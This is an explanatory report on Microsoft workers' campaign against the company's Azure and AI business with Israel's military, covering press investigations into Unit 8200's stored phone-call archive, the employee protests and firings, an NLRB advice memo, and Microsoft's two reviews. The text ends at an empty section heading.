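# Microsoft employee protests over the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI

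## What the Israeli military reportedly used Azure for

In 2024, a group of Microsoft workers called No Azure for Apartheid began campaigning for the company to stop selling cloud computing and artificial intelligence to Israel's military. Microsoft fired several of them after protests. In September 2025, the company disabled some of the services that a military unit used, seven weeks after newspapers reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft continued to do other business with the military, and in June 2026, after a second review, it tightened its rules for conflict zones (The Decoder, 2026).

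Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers rent storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centres instead of buying and running their own servers, and they pay according to use. They can also use ready-made AI services, including speech-to-text, translation and access to the language models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Many of the leaked documents are commercial records, and Azure bills list how much a customer used but not what the customer did with it.

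In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that it supplied Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) with software, professional services and Azure services. The Associated Press found at least 635 separate subscriptions under the ministry's name, listed by division, unit, base or project code word, and one of the names was "8200". Unit 8200 is the military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses communications, roughly as the National Security Agency does for the United States. Israel controls the telecommunications infrastructure of the West Bank and Gaza, and has long intercepted phone calls there.

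Microsoft says its terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Whether the Israeli military broke them therefore depends on what data it stored on Azure. On that reading, an army may store secret files there, even intelligence files, but not a whole population's phone calls.

### Rising sales

The first detailed account came on 23 January 2025 from three outlets working together: the Guardian, +972 Magazine, which is an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, which publishes in Hebrew. They had commercial records from Israel's Ministry of Defense and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, some of which came from the American outlet Drop Site News. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, Unit 8200 and dozens of units in the air, ground and naval forces had bought Azure services. In the first six months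 of the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military's average monthly use of Azure storage was 60 per cent higher than in the four months before. Its use of Azure's AI services grew much faster, reaching seven times the September level in October 2023 and 64 times the September level by March 2024. Translation made up about half of the AI use in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model about a quarter.

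Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the commander of the Israeli military's central computing unit, told a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024 that the ground invasion had overwhelmed the army's own systems, and that it had turned to civilian companies for computing power and AI tools. The logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on the screen behind her. *Revealed* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Israel's Ministry of Defense also bought 19,000 hours of support and consultancy from Microsoft's engineers between October 2023 and June 2024, for about $10 million.

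The records did not specify what the units did with their purchases. About a third were for "air-gapped" systems, which are not connected to the internet or other public networks. This makes intelligence or combat work more likely than office work, but does not establish it. Two sources in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that the intelligence directorate bought Azure storage and AI for gathering intelligence. According to the files, Azure also supported "Rolling Stone", the system the army uses to manage the population registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza.

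The Israeli air force's Ofek unit manages "target banks", databases of potential targets for lethal strikes. +972 Magazine named it among the units using services that Azure provides. Davies and Abraham reported more specifically that Ofek used Microsoft's communications and messaging systems during the offensive. Ofek could have used these systems without Microsoft's software playing any part in choosing targets.

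Microsoft, the military and the ministry did not comment to the reporters. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought GPT-4 through Azure rather than directly from OpenAI.

### From intercepts to targets

A month later the Associated Press reported more directly on how the military used the systems, because one of its sources was an intelligence officer who worked with them. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) drew on internal company data and documents, and on interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most of the interviewees spoke anonymously.

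The Associated Press found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October attack. The January reports had put the increase at 64 times for the same month. Both figures could be right, because the January reports compared March with the whole of September 2023, the Associated Press compared it with a point around the week before the attack, and the two teams may not have counted the same products. But neither published the starting volume, and if it was small, even modest later use would produce a large multiple. The storage figure is more informative. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024.

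According to the officer, the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, and to transcribe and translate it. The officer said analysts could then search the text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or a passage where one person gives another directions. They could pinpoint a location by cross-checking what they found with the military's own targeting systems. Those systems include Gospel, which suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military developed both, and the Associated Press did not report that either ran on Azure. Microsoft's reported role came earlier, in turning recordings into searchable text.

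A translation error can carry through to later steps. One officer told the Associated Press that a machine had mistranslated an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, people talking about payments might have ended up on target lists. The Associated Press did not identify whose translation software had made the error.

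In reply, the military said that people, not machines, make the decisions. It said its analysts use AI to help identify targets and then examine them independently, together with senior officers, weighing the military advantage against the collateral damage as international law requires. It also said an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation that contributes to identifying a target. According to the military, the tools had made its intelligence more accurate and had many times helped minimise civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about American commercial products, and Microsoft declined to comment.

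The same reporters saw the terms of a three-year contract between Microsoft and IMOD that began in 2021. It was worth $133 million, or about $44 million a year, which made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. News of a further deal, worth about $125 million, circulated in September 2026 and originated with *Revealed* (Shehadi, 2026), an article for Middle East Eye. According to Haksöz Haber's *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, a Turkish summary of that article, the figure comes from the Israeli Finance Ministry's report on the 2024 budget, which includes a software licence agreement with Microsoft in a long list of defence purchases. The report is good evidence of the amount but not of how the software was used, because licences can cover ordinary office programs and Microsoft did not confirm what it had supplied. The date and amount would fit a renewal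 of the 2021 contract, but that is a guess.

### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported what some of the storage was for. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draw on the same leaked Microsoft documents and the same interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

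Their account begins in 2015, with a wave of stabbings and other attacks, many of them by Palestinian teenagers previously unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, thought traditional methods could not stop such attackers. An officer who served under him described his answer as "tracking everyone, all the time". One system from this period scanned Palestinians' text messages and gave each message a risk rating. Phone calls were harder to store, because recordings take up far more space than text. On its own servers, Unit 8200 could keep the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. When Sariel took command of the unit in early 2021, he turned to Microsoft for the space to keep everyone else's.

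In November 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. According to internal Microsoft records that the Guardian saw, the unit wanted to move as much as 70 per cent of its data into Azure, including secret and top secret material. Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and moving gradually towards that share, and he called building the partnership "so critical". Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" but does not appear to have mentioned phone calls, and the summaries of the meeting do not mention Palestinians. Microsoft says that Nadella joined for the last ten minutes, that no one discussed what the data contained, and that it is inaccurate to say he gave the project his personal support.

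The two versions conflict less than they seem to. A chief executive can encourage a large customer in ten minutes without knowing what the customer plans to store. The records are good evidence that Nadella wanted the business, but they are not evidence that he knew about the calls.

Employees further down the company seem to have known more. From early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 worked together daily on a customised, segregated area within Azure, with extra security to the unit's standards. The engineers were told not to mention Unit 8200 by name. According to the documents, they understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files, and some staff in Israel, including veterans of the unit, appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. One source thought the purpose was easy to guess once a surveillance agency said that it had run out of server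 space and that the files were audio. Months earlier, in the January reports, an intelligence officer had described Azure staff coming to an army base to discuss building a system on the company's cloud to monitor Palestinians.

Microsoft denied building a cloud-based surveillance system with Unit 8200 or consulting on one. It said it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their phone conversations through its services. The company said the unit had tested security protections of a kind that Microsoft also offers to banks and retailers, and that their relationship was about defending Israel against cyberattacks.

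The system went into operation in 2022. It first covered the West Bank and then Gaza as well, extending the unit's surveillance from suspects to millions of people. The unit's internal slogan for this goal was "A million calls an hour". Calls usually stayed in the cloud for about a month, or longer if officers wanted them. Previously, the unit had to choose a person before it could record their calls. With the archive, an officer who became interested in someone could listen to that person's calls from weeks earlier, when nobody suspected them of anything.

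Three Unit 8200 sources said that the archive of recordings had helped to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One said that before a strike on a person in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. Sources also said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but had no good reason, it used the archive to find a pretext. Some in the unit claimed that colleagues had used it for blackmail or to justify killings after the fact. A senior Microsoft source said that the company had told Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes.

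Several of the same intelligence sources defended the archive, insisting that it had prevented deadly attacks, and one said that saving Israeli lives was Sariel's main motive. It did not prevent the attack of 7 October 2023. The reports include no named case that an outsider could check, either of an attack the archive prevented or of a strike that depended on it. The documents support the claims about the meeting, the engineering and the volume of data. The accounts of how officers used the calls come from anonymous sources, although there are several of them and some were defending the system.

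### What 200 million hours means

According to leaked files cited in the August reports, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters described this as equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but SAN's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a summary by another news outlet, described it as more than 200 million hours of captured phone calls.

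The 200 million hours is an estimate of how much audio would fill 11,500 terabytes, not a count of recordings. Dividing the storage by the hours gives 57.5 megabytes an hour, or about 128 kilobits a second, a common setting for compressed music files. Phone audio can be stored at much lower quality, so the same space could hold many more hours of calls. It could also hold other data, such as satellite images or payroll files. Dozens of military units rent space on Azure, and both outlets acknowledged that the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The Associated Press figure for all of the military's data on Microsoft's servers a year earlier was higher, at 13,600 terabytes.

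The storage space was large enough for the slogan's million calls an hour. At that rate, the unit would collect 720 million calls in 30 days, and 200 million hours of audio would allow nearly 17 minutes for each. The reports do not give a measured rate, so it is unclear whether the unit ever collected that many.

Storing the data abroad had worried some Israeli officials from the start. According to +972 Magazine, a 2022 internal Justice Ministry opinion noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and warned that such laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The Netherlands was working on similar legislation. Some in Unit 8200 were uneasy about keeping sensitive material overseas, and one source said Microsoft's servers cost significantly more than buying equipment would have. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that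 the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Sariel declined to comment. The military first told the reporters that it works with civilian companies under "legally supervised agreements" and follows international law, with the aim of countering terrorism. After publication it sent the Guardian a second statement, which thanked Microsoft for its help with cybersecurity and denied that the company was storing or processing data with the military, or ever had. Taken literally, the denial is hard to believe, because Azure stores and processes data, and Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the ministry with Azure services. The military may have meant only that it rented the space and Microsoft's staff were not involved with the data, but that is also hard to reconcile with the records of daily contact between engineers from both sides.

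## The workers' case, their protests and the dismissals

The dispute inside Microsoft began over the war and later turned to Azure. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, employees argued on Viva Engage, the company's internal message board. The Guardian, in *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza*, reported that several pleas for compassion towards Palestinians drew the reply "terrorist supporters". One employee called Palestinians "Killers. Terrorists. Monsters." Another complained to the company about colleagues who described Israel's actions as "ethnic cleansing". On 16 November 2023 Microsoft stopped staff from posting in the board's "All Company" channel, which reaches 400,000 employees and vendors. Employees critical of Israel came to believe that the company censored them but not Israel's supporters.

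At first the employees mainly wanted Microsoft to take a public position, and more than 1,000 signed a petition asking it to call for a ceasefire. Hossam Nasr, a software engineer who became the campaign's best-known organiser, told the Guardian that employees then turned their attention to the company's own business. By mid-2024 he and others were organising No Azure for Apartheid, part of the wider No Tech for Apartheid campaign. The press investigations of early 2025 brought in more people. Anna Hattle, an engineer with nearly five years at Microsoft, said the articles were "absolutely critical" to organising, because employees who do not know what the army does with their work have no reason to object.

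### The campaign's argument

In its Action Network petition, *Microsoft*, the campaign makes four demands. It wants Microsoft to end all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government, to disclose all its ties to them and to weapons manufacturers and submit to an independent audit, to call for a permanent ceasefire, and to protect employees who speak, act or raise money for Palestinians on company platforms. The first demand extends well beyond Unit 8200 to civilian ministries. By August 2025 the campaign was also asking for reparations to Palestinians.

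The workers base these demands on their responsibility for what they make. *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (Arria, 2025) quotes the petition's claim that cloud and AI products can enable any customer to violate human rights, and that the people who build them cannot stand by. Another argument is that staff never agreed to do military work. Joe Lopez, a 26-year-old engineer in Microsoft's chip business, did not consider himself an activist but did not want to work for a defence contractor.

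An individual employee cannot easily opt out, either. Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer working on AI, told the Guardian that she could not find out whether the army used her work, because Microsoft "anonymizes" its contracts with the Israeli government. She was also not confident that her pay came from other sources. This is a good reason to demand disclosure, even for someone who doubts the rest of the campaign's case. Some campaigners claim more than the evidence supports. Another engineer, Vaniya Agrawal, said that "Cloud and AI are just as deadly as bombs and bullets", but the reporting on Microsoft's role mostly concerns storage, transcription and translation. Those services are not weapons in the way bombs are, though they may have helped officers choose targets, which is serious.

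The workers also say they tried internal channels first. The day after the Associated Press published its investigation in February 2025, an employee asked senior leaders on Viva Engage whether Microsoft had abandoned its human rights commitments. The post had disappeared by the next morning. Nearly all the top-ranked employee questions for a company-wide event that May were about Israel, and executives did not address the subject, according to Day and Ford's August 2025 Bloomberg report, *Microsoft asked FBI for help tracking Palestinian protests*.

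By the end of August 2025, more than 2,000 employees had signed the petition, according to Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025). That is about 1 per cent of Microsoft's workforce of more than 200,000. The active group was far smaller. One member estimated that it could count on about 200 current and former employees. Fear of losing their jobs probably kept some sympathisers from signing, but nobody outside the campaign has published a count or a survey of staff opinion. The top-ranked questions suggest wider interest, though a small, organised group can push questions up a list.

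### Protests and consequences

The campaigners had seen Google fire more than 50 workers in 2024 after protests over its cloud contract with Israel. Day and Ford observed that the Microsoft group generally avoided actions that lead to mass firings, and drew on people who were ready to resign anyway.

| Date | Action | Who | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | Lunchtime vigil and fundraiser at the Redmond headquarters | Organisers Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr | Fired both by phone that night |
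| 24 February 2025 | T-shirt protest at a staff meeting with Satya Nadella | Five employees | Removed them from the room; did not say whether it disciplined them |
| 20 March 2025 | Interruption of Brad Smith and former chief executive Steve Ballmer in Seattle | One current and one former employee | No reported dismissal |
| 4 April 2025 | Interruptions of the 50th-anniversary event | Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal | Fired Aboussad; the two sides disagree about Agrawal |
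| 19 May 2025 | Interruption of Nadella's speech at the Build developer conference | Joe Lopez | Fired him that evening |
| 19–20 August 2025 | Encampment at the headquarters | Current and former employees and outsiders | Treated it as a police matter; police arrested 18 or 20 people on the second day |
| 26 August 2025 | Sit-in at Brad Smith's office | Anna Hattle, Riki Fameli and five others | Fired Hattle and Fameli the next day; police arrested all seven |
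| 28 August 2025 | Dismissals after that month's protests on campus | Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan | Fired both |

That makes eight dismissals in ten months, or nine with Agrawal.

The vigil led to the first two dismissals. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that Mohamed, a data scientist from Egypt, had two months to find a new job and transfer his work visa, or face deportation. Nasr said that the watchdog group Stop Antisemitism had announced his firing on social media more than an hour before Microsoft called him. Months earlier, the same group had urged Nadella to act against him. The workers' campaign alleged collusion and demanded an investigation of the human resources department. The timing suggests that somebody leaked the decision, but does not show that Stop Antisemitism influenced it. The group did not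 respond when the Associated Press asked how it had known.

The anniversary event reached a much larger audience. Aboussad and Agrawal, who had already decided to leave Microsoft, drove to the campus together and pretended not to know each other. During a livestreamed speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the company's consumer AI business, Aboussad walked to the stage, shouted that Microsoft sold "AI weapons" to the Israeli military and threw a keffiyeh, the traditional Palestinian scarf. About 90 minutes later, Agrawal interrupted a panel with Nadella, Ballmer and Bill Gates. Videos of the two protests drew millions of views, and a Kuwaiti businessman publicly offered Aboussad a job.

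Aboussad learned on a video call the following Monday that she had lost her job (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest*). A Microsoft spokesperson told The Jerusalem Post that the company had fired one protester and that the other had resigned (*Anti-Israel Microsoft employee fired after disrupting Microsoft anniversary event*). The campaign said Microsoft had terminated both. Both accounts would be true if Agrawal gave notice and Microsoft then ended her job early, but that is a guess.

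A few weeks later Microsoft asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for intelligence about pro-Palestinian protests against the company. In an email that Day and Ford saw, a director of investigations told the FBI that Nasr, by then a former employee, had been "quite active in his posts targeting Microsoft". The company had some reason to expect disruption at Build, because protesters had shut down a freeway near the venue the year before. The organisers installed airport-style security and banned clothing that represented "activist groups". Lopez still got in, stood on his chair and accused Nadella of perpetuating war crimes. Fortune (2025) reported that protesters disrupted at least three executives' talks during the conference.

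The August protests went furthest, and came two weeks after the reports on the archive of phone calls. On August 19, protesters occupied a plaza at the headquarters and put up tents. They declared the plaza a "Free Zone" and held placards reading "Join The Worker Intifada – No Labor for Genocide", according to Buncombe's *Protest at Microsoft HQ targets alleged ties to Israeli military* (2025). When a police officer threatened to arrest them for trespassing, they moved to a public sidewalk. They came back the next day, built barricades and linked arms, and police led them away one by one. Day and Ford counted 20 arrests, while Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025) gives 18. Smith said most of those arrested had never worked for Microsoft. The company accused the protesters of vandalism and of taking tables and tents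 from small businesses at a farmers' market for employees. The fired workers denied any vandalism or violence, and Lopez said four officers had tackled him as he tried to leave.

On 26 August seven people entered Smith's office, hung banners and livestreamed the occupation. They renamed the office after Mai Ubeid, a Palestinian engineer killed in Gaza. Only two of the seven, Hattle and Fameli, still worked for Microsoft. Both faced charges of trespassing and obstructing officers, and Microsoft fired them by voicemail. A spokesman cited "serious breaches" of policy and a "break-in at the executive offices", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. LeadDev's *Why did Microsoft just fire employee protesters?* (2025) also names Jaradat, an escalation engineer, and Shan, a senior product manager, whom Microsoft dismissed on 28 August. Shan, who had spoken at the encampment and expected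 to lose his job, told Bloomberg, "All I'm giving up is a cushy six-figure tech job."

### The email filter

During the week of Build in May 2025, employees discovered that internal emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide" were not getting through. In a statement obtained by Nolan (2025) for *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'*, Microsoft said people had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues over a couple of days. The company called unsolicited mass email inappropriate at work. It said it had a forum for employees who had opted in to political discussions and had tried to reduce such emails to those who had not.

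Mass email was a real problem. Lopez had sent one about his protest, and in December 2024 another employee, Angela Yu, had announced her resignation to nearly 30,000 people and urged them to sign the petition. But a limit on the number of recipients would have dealt with mass email on any subject, while a filter for particular words can also block a message to one colleague or a manager.

Jaradat said that the filter applied to all internal email, and that messages with those words either never arrived or arrived hours late, presumably after somebody had read them. This mattered to the workers because Microsoft was telling them to use the proper channels instead of protesting. The company's statement referred only to mass email and did not explain how the filter selected messages, so outsiders cannot tell how many ordinary messages it stopped. But even Microsoft said the aim was to reduce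 "politically focused emails", and the words employees identified came from one side's protest.

### Disruption or dissent

Microsoft says it disciplines people for how they protest, not for their opinions. After both the February staff meeting and the April anniversary, it said that it provides "many avenues for all voices to be heard", asks people not to disrupt business, and asks them to relocate if they do. It told Aboussad in her termination letter that she could have raised her concerns confidentially with a manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two Microsoft workers fired after protests during 50th anniversary events*. Microsoft cited policy violations and safety concerns for the four August dismissals.

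Most of the cases fit that account. Few employers would keep someone who had shouted down the chief executive or occupied the president's office, whatever the cause. The February protest was much quieter. Five employees stood near Nadella in T-shirts that together spelled "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?", and he went on talking while two men ushered them out. Microsoft did not answer when Biesecker (2025) asked whether they would face discipline, according to *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI*. Nobody has reported that it fired them for that protest. Microsoft also reinstated two employees it had suspended for sending mass emails that criticized its work with Israel.

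The dismissals over the vigil are the hardest for Microsoft to defend, because nobody interrupted a speech or entered an office. Mohamed and Nasr said that the vigil resembled the charity events that the company allows during its annual giving campaign. They called their dismissal retaliation and said that it followed a year in which managers had intimidated staff who spoke up for Palestinians. Nasr also said that the vigil was meant to draw attention to Microsoft's complicity, so it was a protest as well as a fundraiser.

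In April 2025 a worker took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces American labour law in private companies. The NLRB's docket, *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), does not name the worker. The law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", meaning roughly to improve their pay, conditions or position as employees, but it does not protect political speech as such. The board's regional office in Seattle asked the Division of Advice, a group of lawyers under the board's General Counsel, whether the dismissals were legal.

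The lawyers answered on 10 July 2026, in the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). They concluded that the dismissals were lawful because the vigil was not protected. Its aims were to make Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli government, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for relief, none of which concerned working conditions. Its only connection to the workplace was through the invitation, which linked to a campaign toolkit, which in turn linked to the petition of 15 May 2024. One of the petition's demands concerned employees' safety and free speech. The worker also argued that the business with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, and so its profits and its employees' pay. The lawyers thought both connections too remote.

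They also found too little evidence that Microsoft's stated reasons were a pretext. Security staff had told the organisers beforehand that they could not hold the event on campus because it was unauthorised, advertised to outsiders and sponsored by an outside organisation. Security repeatedly asked them to move to public land nearby, but they went ahead with amplification and a large crowd. Microsoft had taken no action against the worker for helping to launch the campaign or distributing its petition. It had earlier disciplined the worker for two offensive comments, but not for many other messages about the war.

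The lawyers' memo is the best available evidence that Microsoft did not fire the organisers simply for their views. But the lawyers did not compare the vigil with other charity events on campus, so the memo does not settle the workers' main complaint, which was unequal treatment. They also did not have to decide whether firing was a proportionate penalty.

The advice is also not a board ruling. Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*, noted that it is not binding and is stricter than the board's 2024 *Home Depot* decision. In that case, the board protected an employee who refused to remove a "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) message from a work apron, because the message grew out of complaints about racial discrimination at the same store. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) explains that under *Home Depot* it is enough for one objective of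 a protest to concern working conditions, even if others predominate. A vigil called openly to demand protection for pro-Palestinian staff would have had a better chance under that test.

The advice may still decide the matter in practice, because the lawyers told the Seattle office to dismiss the charge unless the worker withdrew it. Workers cannot take such claims to court themselves, as three Democratic members of Congress, Scott, Omar and McBath (2026), pointed out in a letter to the General Counsel, Crystal Carey. They asked about her recusals in cases involving former clients, particularly Amazon, and did not mention the vigil. Carey had also represented Microsoft. Another NLRB docket, also titled *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), lists her as a lawyer for the company in a case that an unnamed individual filed in May 2025. That charge, listed as open, alleges retaliation and coercive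 workplace rules. It is unclear whether Carey took part in the advice on the vigil.

Microsoft's account is therefore more convincing for the dismissals than for its treatment of speech in general. Removing a question about a news article or filtering the word "Gaza" is hard to describe as a response to disruption alone.

### Colleagues who objected

Some employees thought Microsoft had been too lenient with the campaign. Soon after the October 2023 attack, Jewish employees complained of rising antisemitism at the company. In November 2023 Microsoft cancelled a talk by the Palestinian journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin after Israeli employees accused its organisers of antisemitism. Biesecker reported in February 2025 that some supporters of Israel said their pro-Palestinian colleagues made them feel unsafe.

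Tensions peaked with the encampment. "Intifada" is Arabic for "uprising", and the campaign used it to call on workers to rebel, but for many Israelis and Jews the word recalls the suicide bombings of the second intifada in the early 2000s. JNS's *'Worker intifada' at Microsoft leaves some Jewish employees feeling abandoned* quotes a Jewish project manager who no longer felt safe at work. Steven Phillips, who runs a global network of Jewish employee groups, told JNS that a number of Jewish employees had avoided the campus during the protests, and that Microsoft had not responded to its Jewish staff group about them. His evidence is second-hand, but it comes from people who were in touch with him at the time.

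Others at the headquarters were unpersuaded. Nasr took a microphone on the plaza and asked "friends and colleagues" at lunch to join him, but nobody appeared to. A few clapped, some booed, and one man shouted "Shame on Hamas". The following Sunday, protesters in kayaks chanted the names of Nadella and Smith near their lakeside homes. Smith said that vandalism and destructive behaviour had taken the matter beyond dialogue with employees, although executives continued to meet staff groups.

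### After the August dismissals

The campaign continued after Microsoft disabled some of the military's services in September 2025. That November, a former employee, Patrick Fort, interrupted Judson Althoff, the head of Microsoft's commercial business, at the Ignite conference in San Francisco, according to a transcript in Radio Free's *Microsoft workers refuse to be complicit in the genocide* (2025). The group protested at the Build conference for the third year running on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to its press release in The Arab Daily News' *Workers Protest Microsoft's Build Conference for Third Year in a Row* (2026).

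Later that month the protests reached a data centre in northern Italy. Nour, a technician who looked after the servers' cooling and power supply, had worked there for almost two years when he resigned on 26 June in an email to thousands of colleagues across Europe. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported that he accused Microsoft of fuelling genocide and urged his colleagues to join a "worker intifada". In August, a year after the encampment, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that Nasr and other organisers said Microsoft still had to end its business with Israel's military.

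## Microsoft's case, its two reviews and the September 2025 cut-off

Microsoft has defended its business with Israel's military mainly by saying that Israel's defence ministry (IMOD) is a customer like any other. Its May 2025 statement described "a standard commercial relationship" under its usual terms of service, including an acceptable use policy and a code of conduct for AI. Customers must, for example, keep humans overseeing their AI systems and control who has access to them. Microsoft also said that militaries typically use their own software or software from defence suppliers for surveillance and operations, and that it had not provided IMOD with such software.

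Smith told employees in September 2025 that "Microsoft is not a government or a country." On this view, a company does not need a position on a war. It sets conditions for the use of its products and acts when a customer breaks them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described even this as unusual, comparing it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it could use its tanks for (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

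The argument explains why Microsoft need not boycott Israel's military, but gives no reason to keep selling to it. Smith then said that a company decides for itself what to offer its customers, and he was announcing that Microsoft had stopped offering something to one of them. The campaign wanted Microsoft to make a bigger decision of the same kind.

Microsoft most readily defends its cybersecurity work for the Israeli military. Smith told reporters in August 2025 that the "vast majority" of the company's work for the military protected Israel's cybersecurity against threats from Iran and Russia, often in coordination with neighbours such as the United Arab Emirates (GeekWire). Someone who opposes the war could still accept that work as legitimate. But Smith gave no figures, and the commercial records leaked in January 2025 showed plenty of other business with the military.

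Smith's other defence was privacy: he said Microsoft does not open its customers' content in this type of investigation. Companies and governments keep confidential files on Azure, and would have less reason to trust it if Microsoft opened them because of a newspaper report. Smith also said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and has applied that principle in every country for more than two decades. Both principles are reasonable, but the first makes the second hard to enforce, because Microsoft has to rely on bills, emails, its own staff and leaks to find out whether a customer is breaking the rules.

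Microsoft acknowledged one exception to its ordinary commercial relationship with the Israeli government. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, it gave the government "limited emergency support" to help rescue hostages, including special access to technology beyond its contracts. It approved some requests and refused others, and said it had respected the privacy and other rights of civilians in Gaza. Biesecker and colleagues asked what the help consisted of and how Microsoft had protected those rights, but got no answer. Their article also describes two hostage rescues, in February and June 2024, in which Israeli forces killed large numbers of Palestinians. These took place months after the period Microsoft described, and nobody has shown that they were connected to its emergency support.

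### The May 2025 review

After press investigations in January and February 2025 and complaints from employees, Microsoft carried out a first, internal review and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding. The work included interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. On 15 May Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that IMOD had broken the terms of service.

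Microsoft said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or the ministry's work on clouds run by other providers. Both limits are real, but they do not explain why the review missed the archive of phone calls, which was reportedly on Azure itself.

Microsoft did not identify the outside firm or publish its report. It also would not tell Biesecker and colleagues whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. A year later it disclosed that the firm was a law firm but still did not name it. Cindy Cohn, the executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but found the statement hard to reconcile with events on the ground. The workers' campaign demanded the full report.

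### The Covington review

When the Guardian and its partners reported on the archive in August 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson at first cited the company's "previous independent investigation" as evidence that it took the allegations seriously (Arab News). Within days, on 15 August, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The campaign called this another delaying tactic. Smith was more open about the allegations than the company had been in May, saying on 26 August that some of the Guardian's information was false, some was true, and much of it "needs to be tested".

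The reviewers examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages, but not customer content. These business records could show the size of a customer's account and the correspondence about its contract, but not what the customer stored there.

On 25 September, while the review was still under way, Smith reported evidence that supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting". His two examples were IMOD's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, neither of which breaks any rule in itself. He did not name the unit or say that the stored data consisted of phone calls.

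Several news outlets simplified Smith's account. JNS wrote that Microsoft had acted "after confirming" that Unit 8200 used Azure to support the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. An Associated Press article, published by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, said a company review "had determined" that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. But the article also noted that Microsoft would not say whether Unit 8200 was involved. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, kept closer to Smith's wording, writing that "preliminary evidence supported a media investigation".

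Even so, Microsoft must have suspected more than heavy use of storage, or it would have had no reason to disable anything. It seems to have been blunter in private. Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, relays the Guardian's report that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had "violated the company's terms of service". Microsoft later disclosed that it had given IMOD a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with those terms. It did not disclose the ministry's answer or mention restoring any service. Microsoft most likely thought a breach was probable enough to act on, although it had not seen the data.

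Neither review could establish what the files contained, whose calls they held or what officers did with them, which also limits the May finding about harm. Some sources described officers listening to recordings before airstrikes, but Microsoft's accounts would probably not show why an officer had listened. In its final summary in June 2026, Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew the May finding.

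### Why the second review found more

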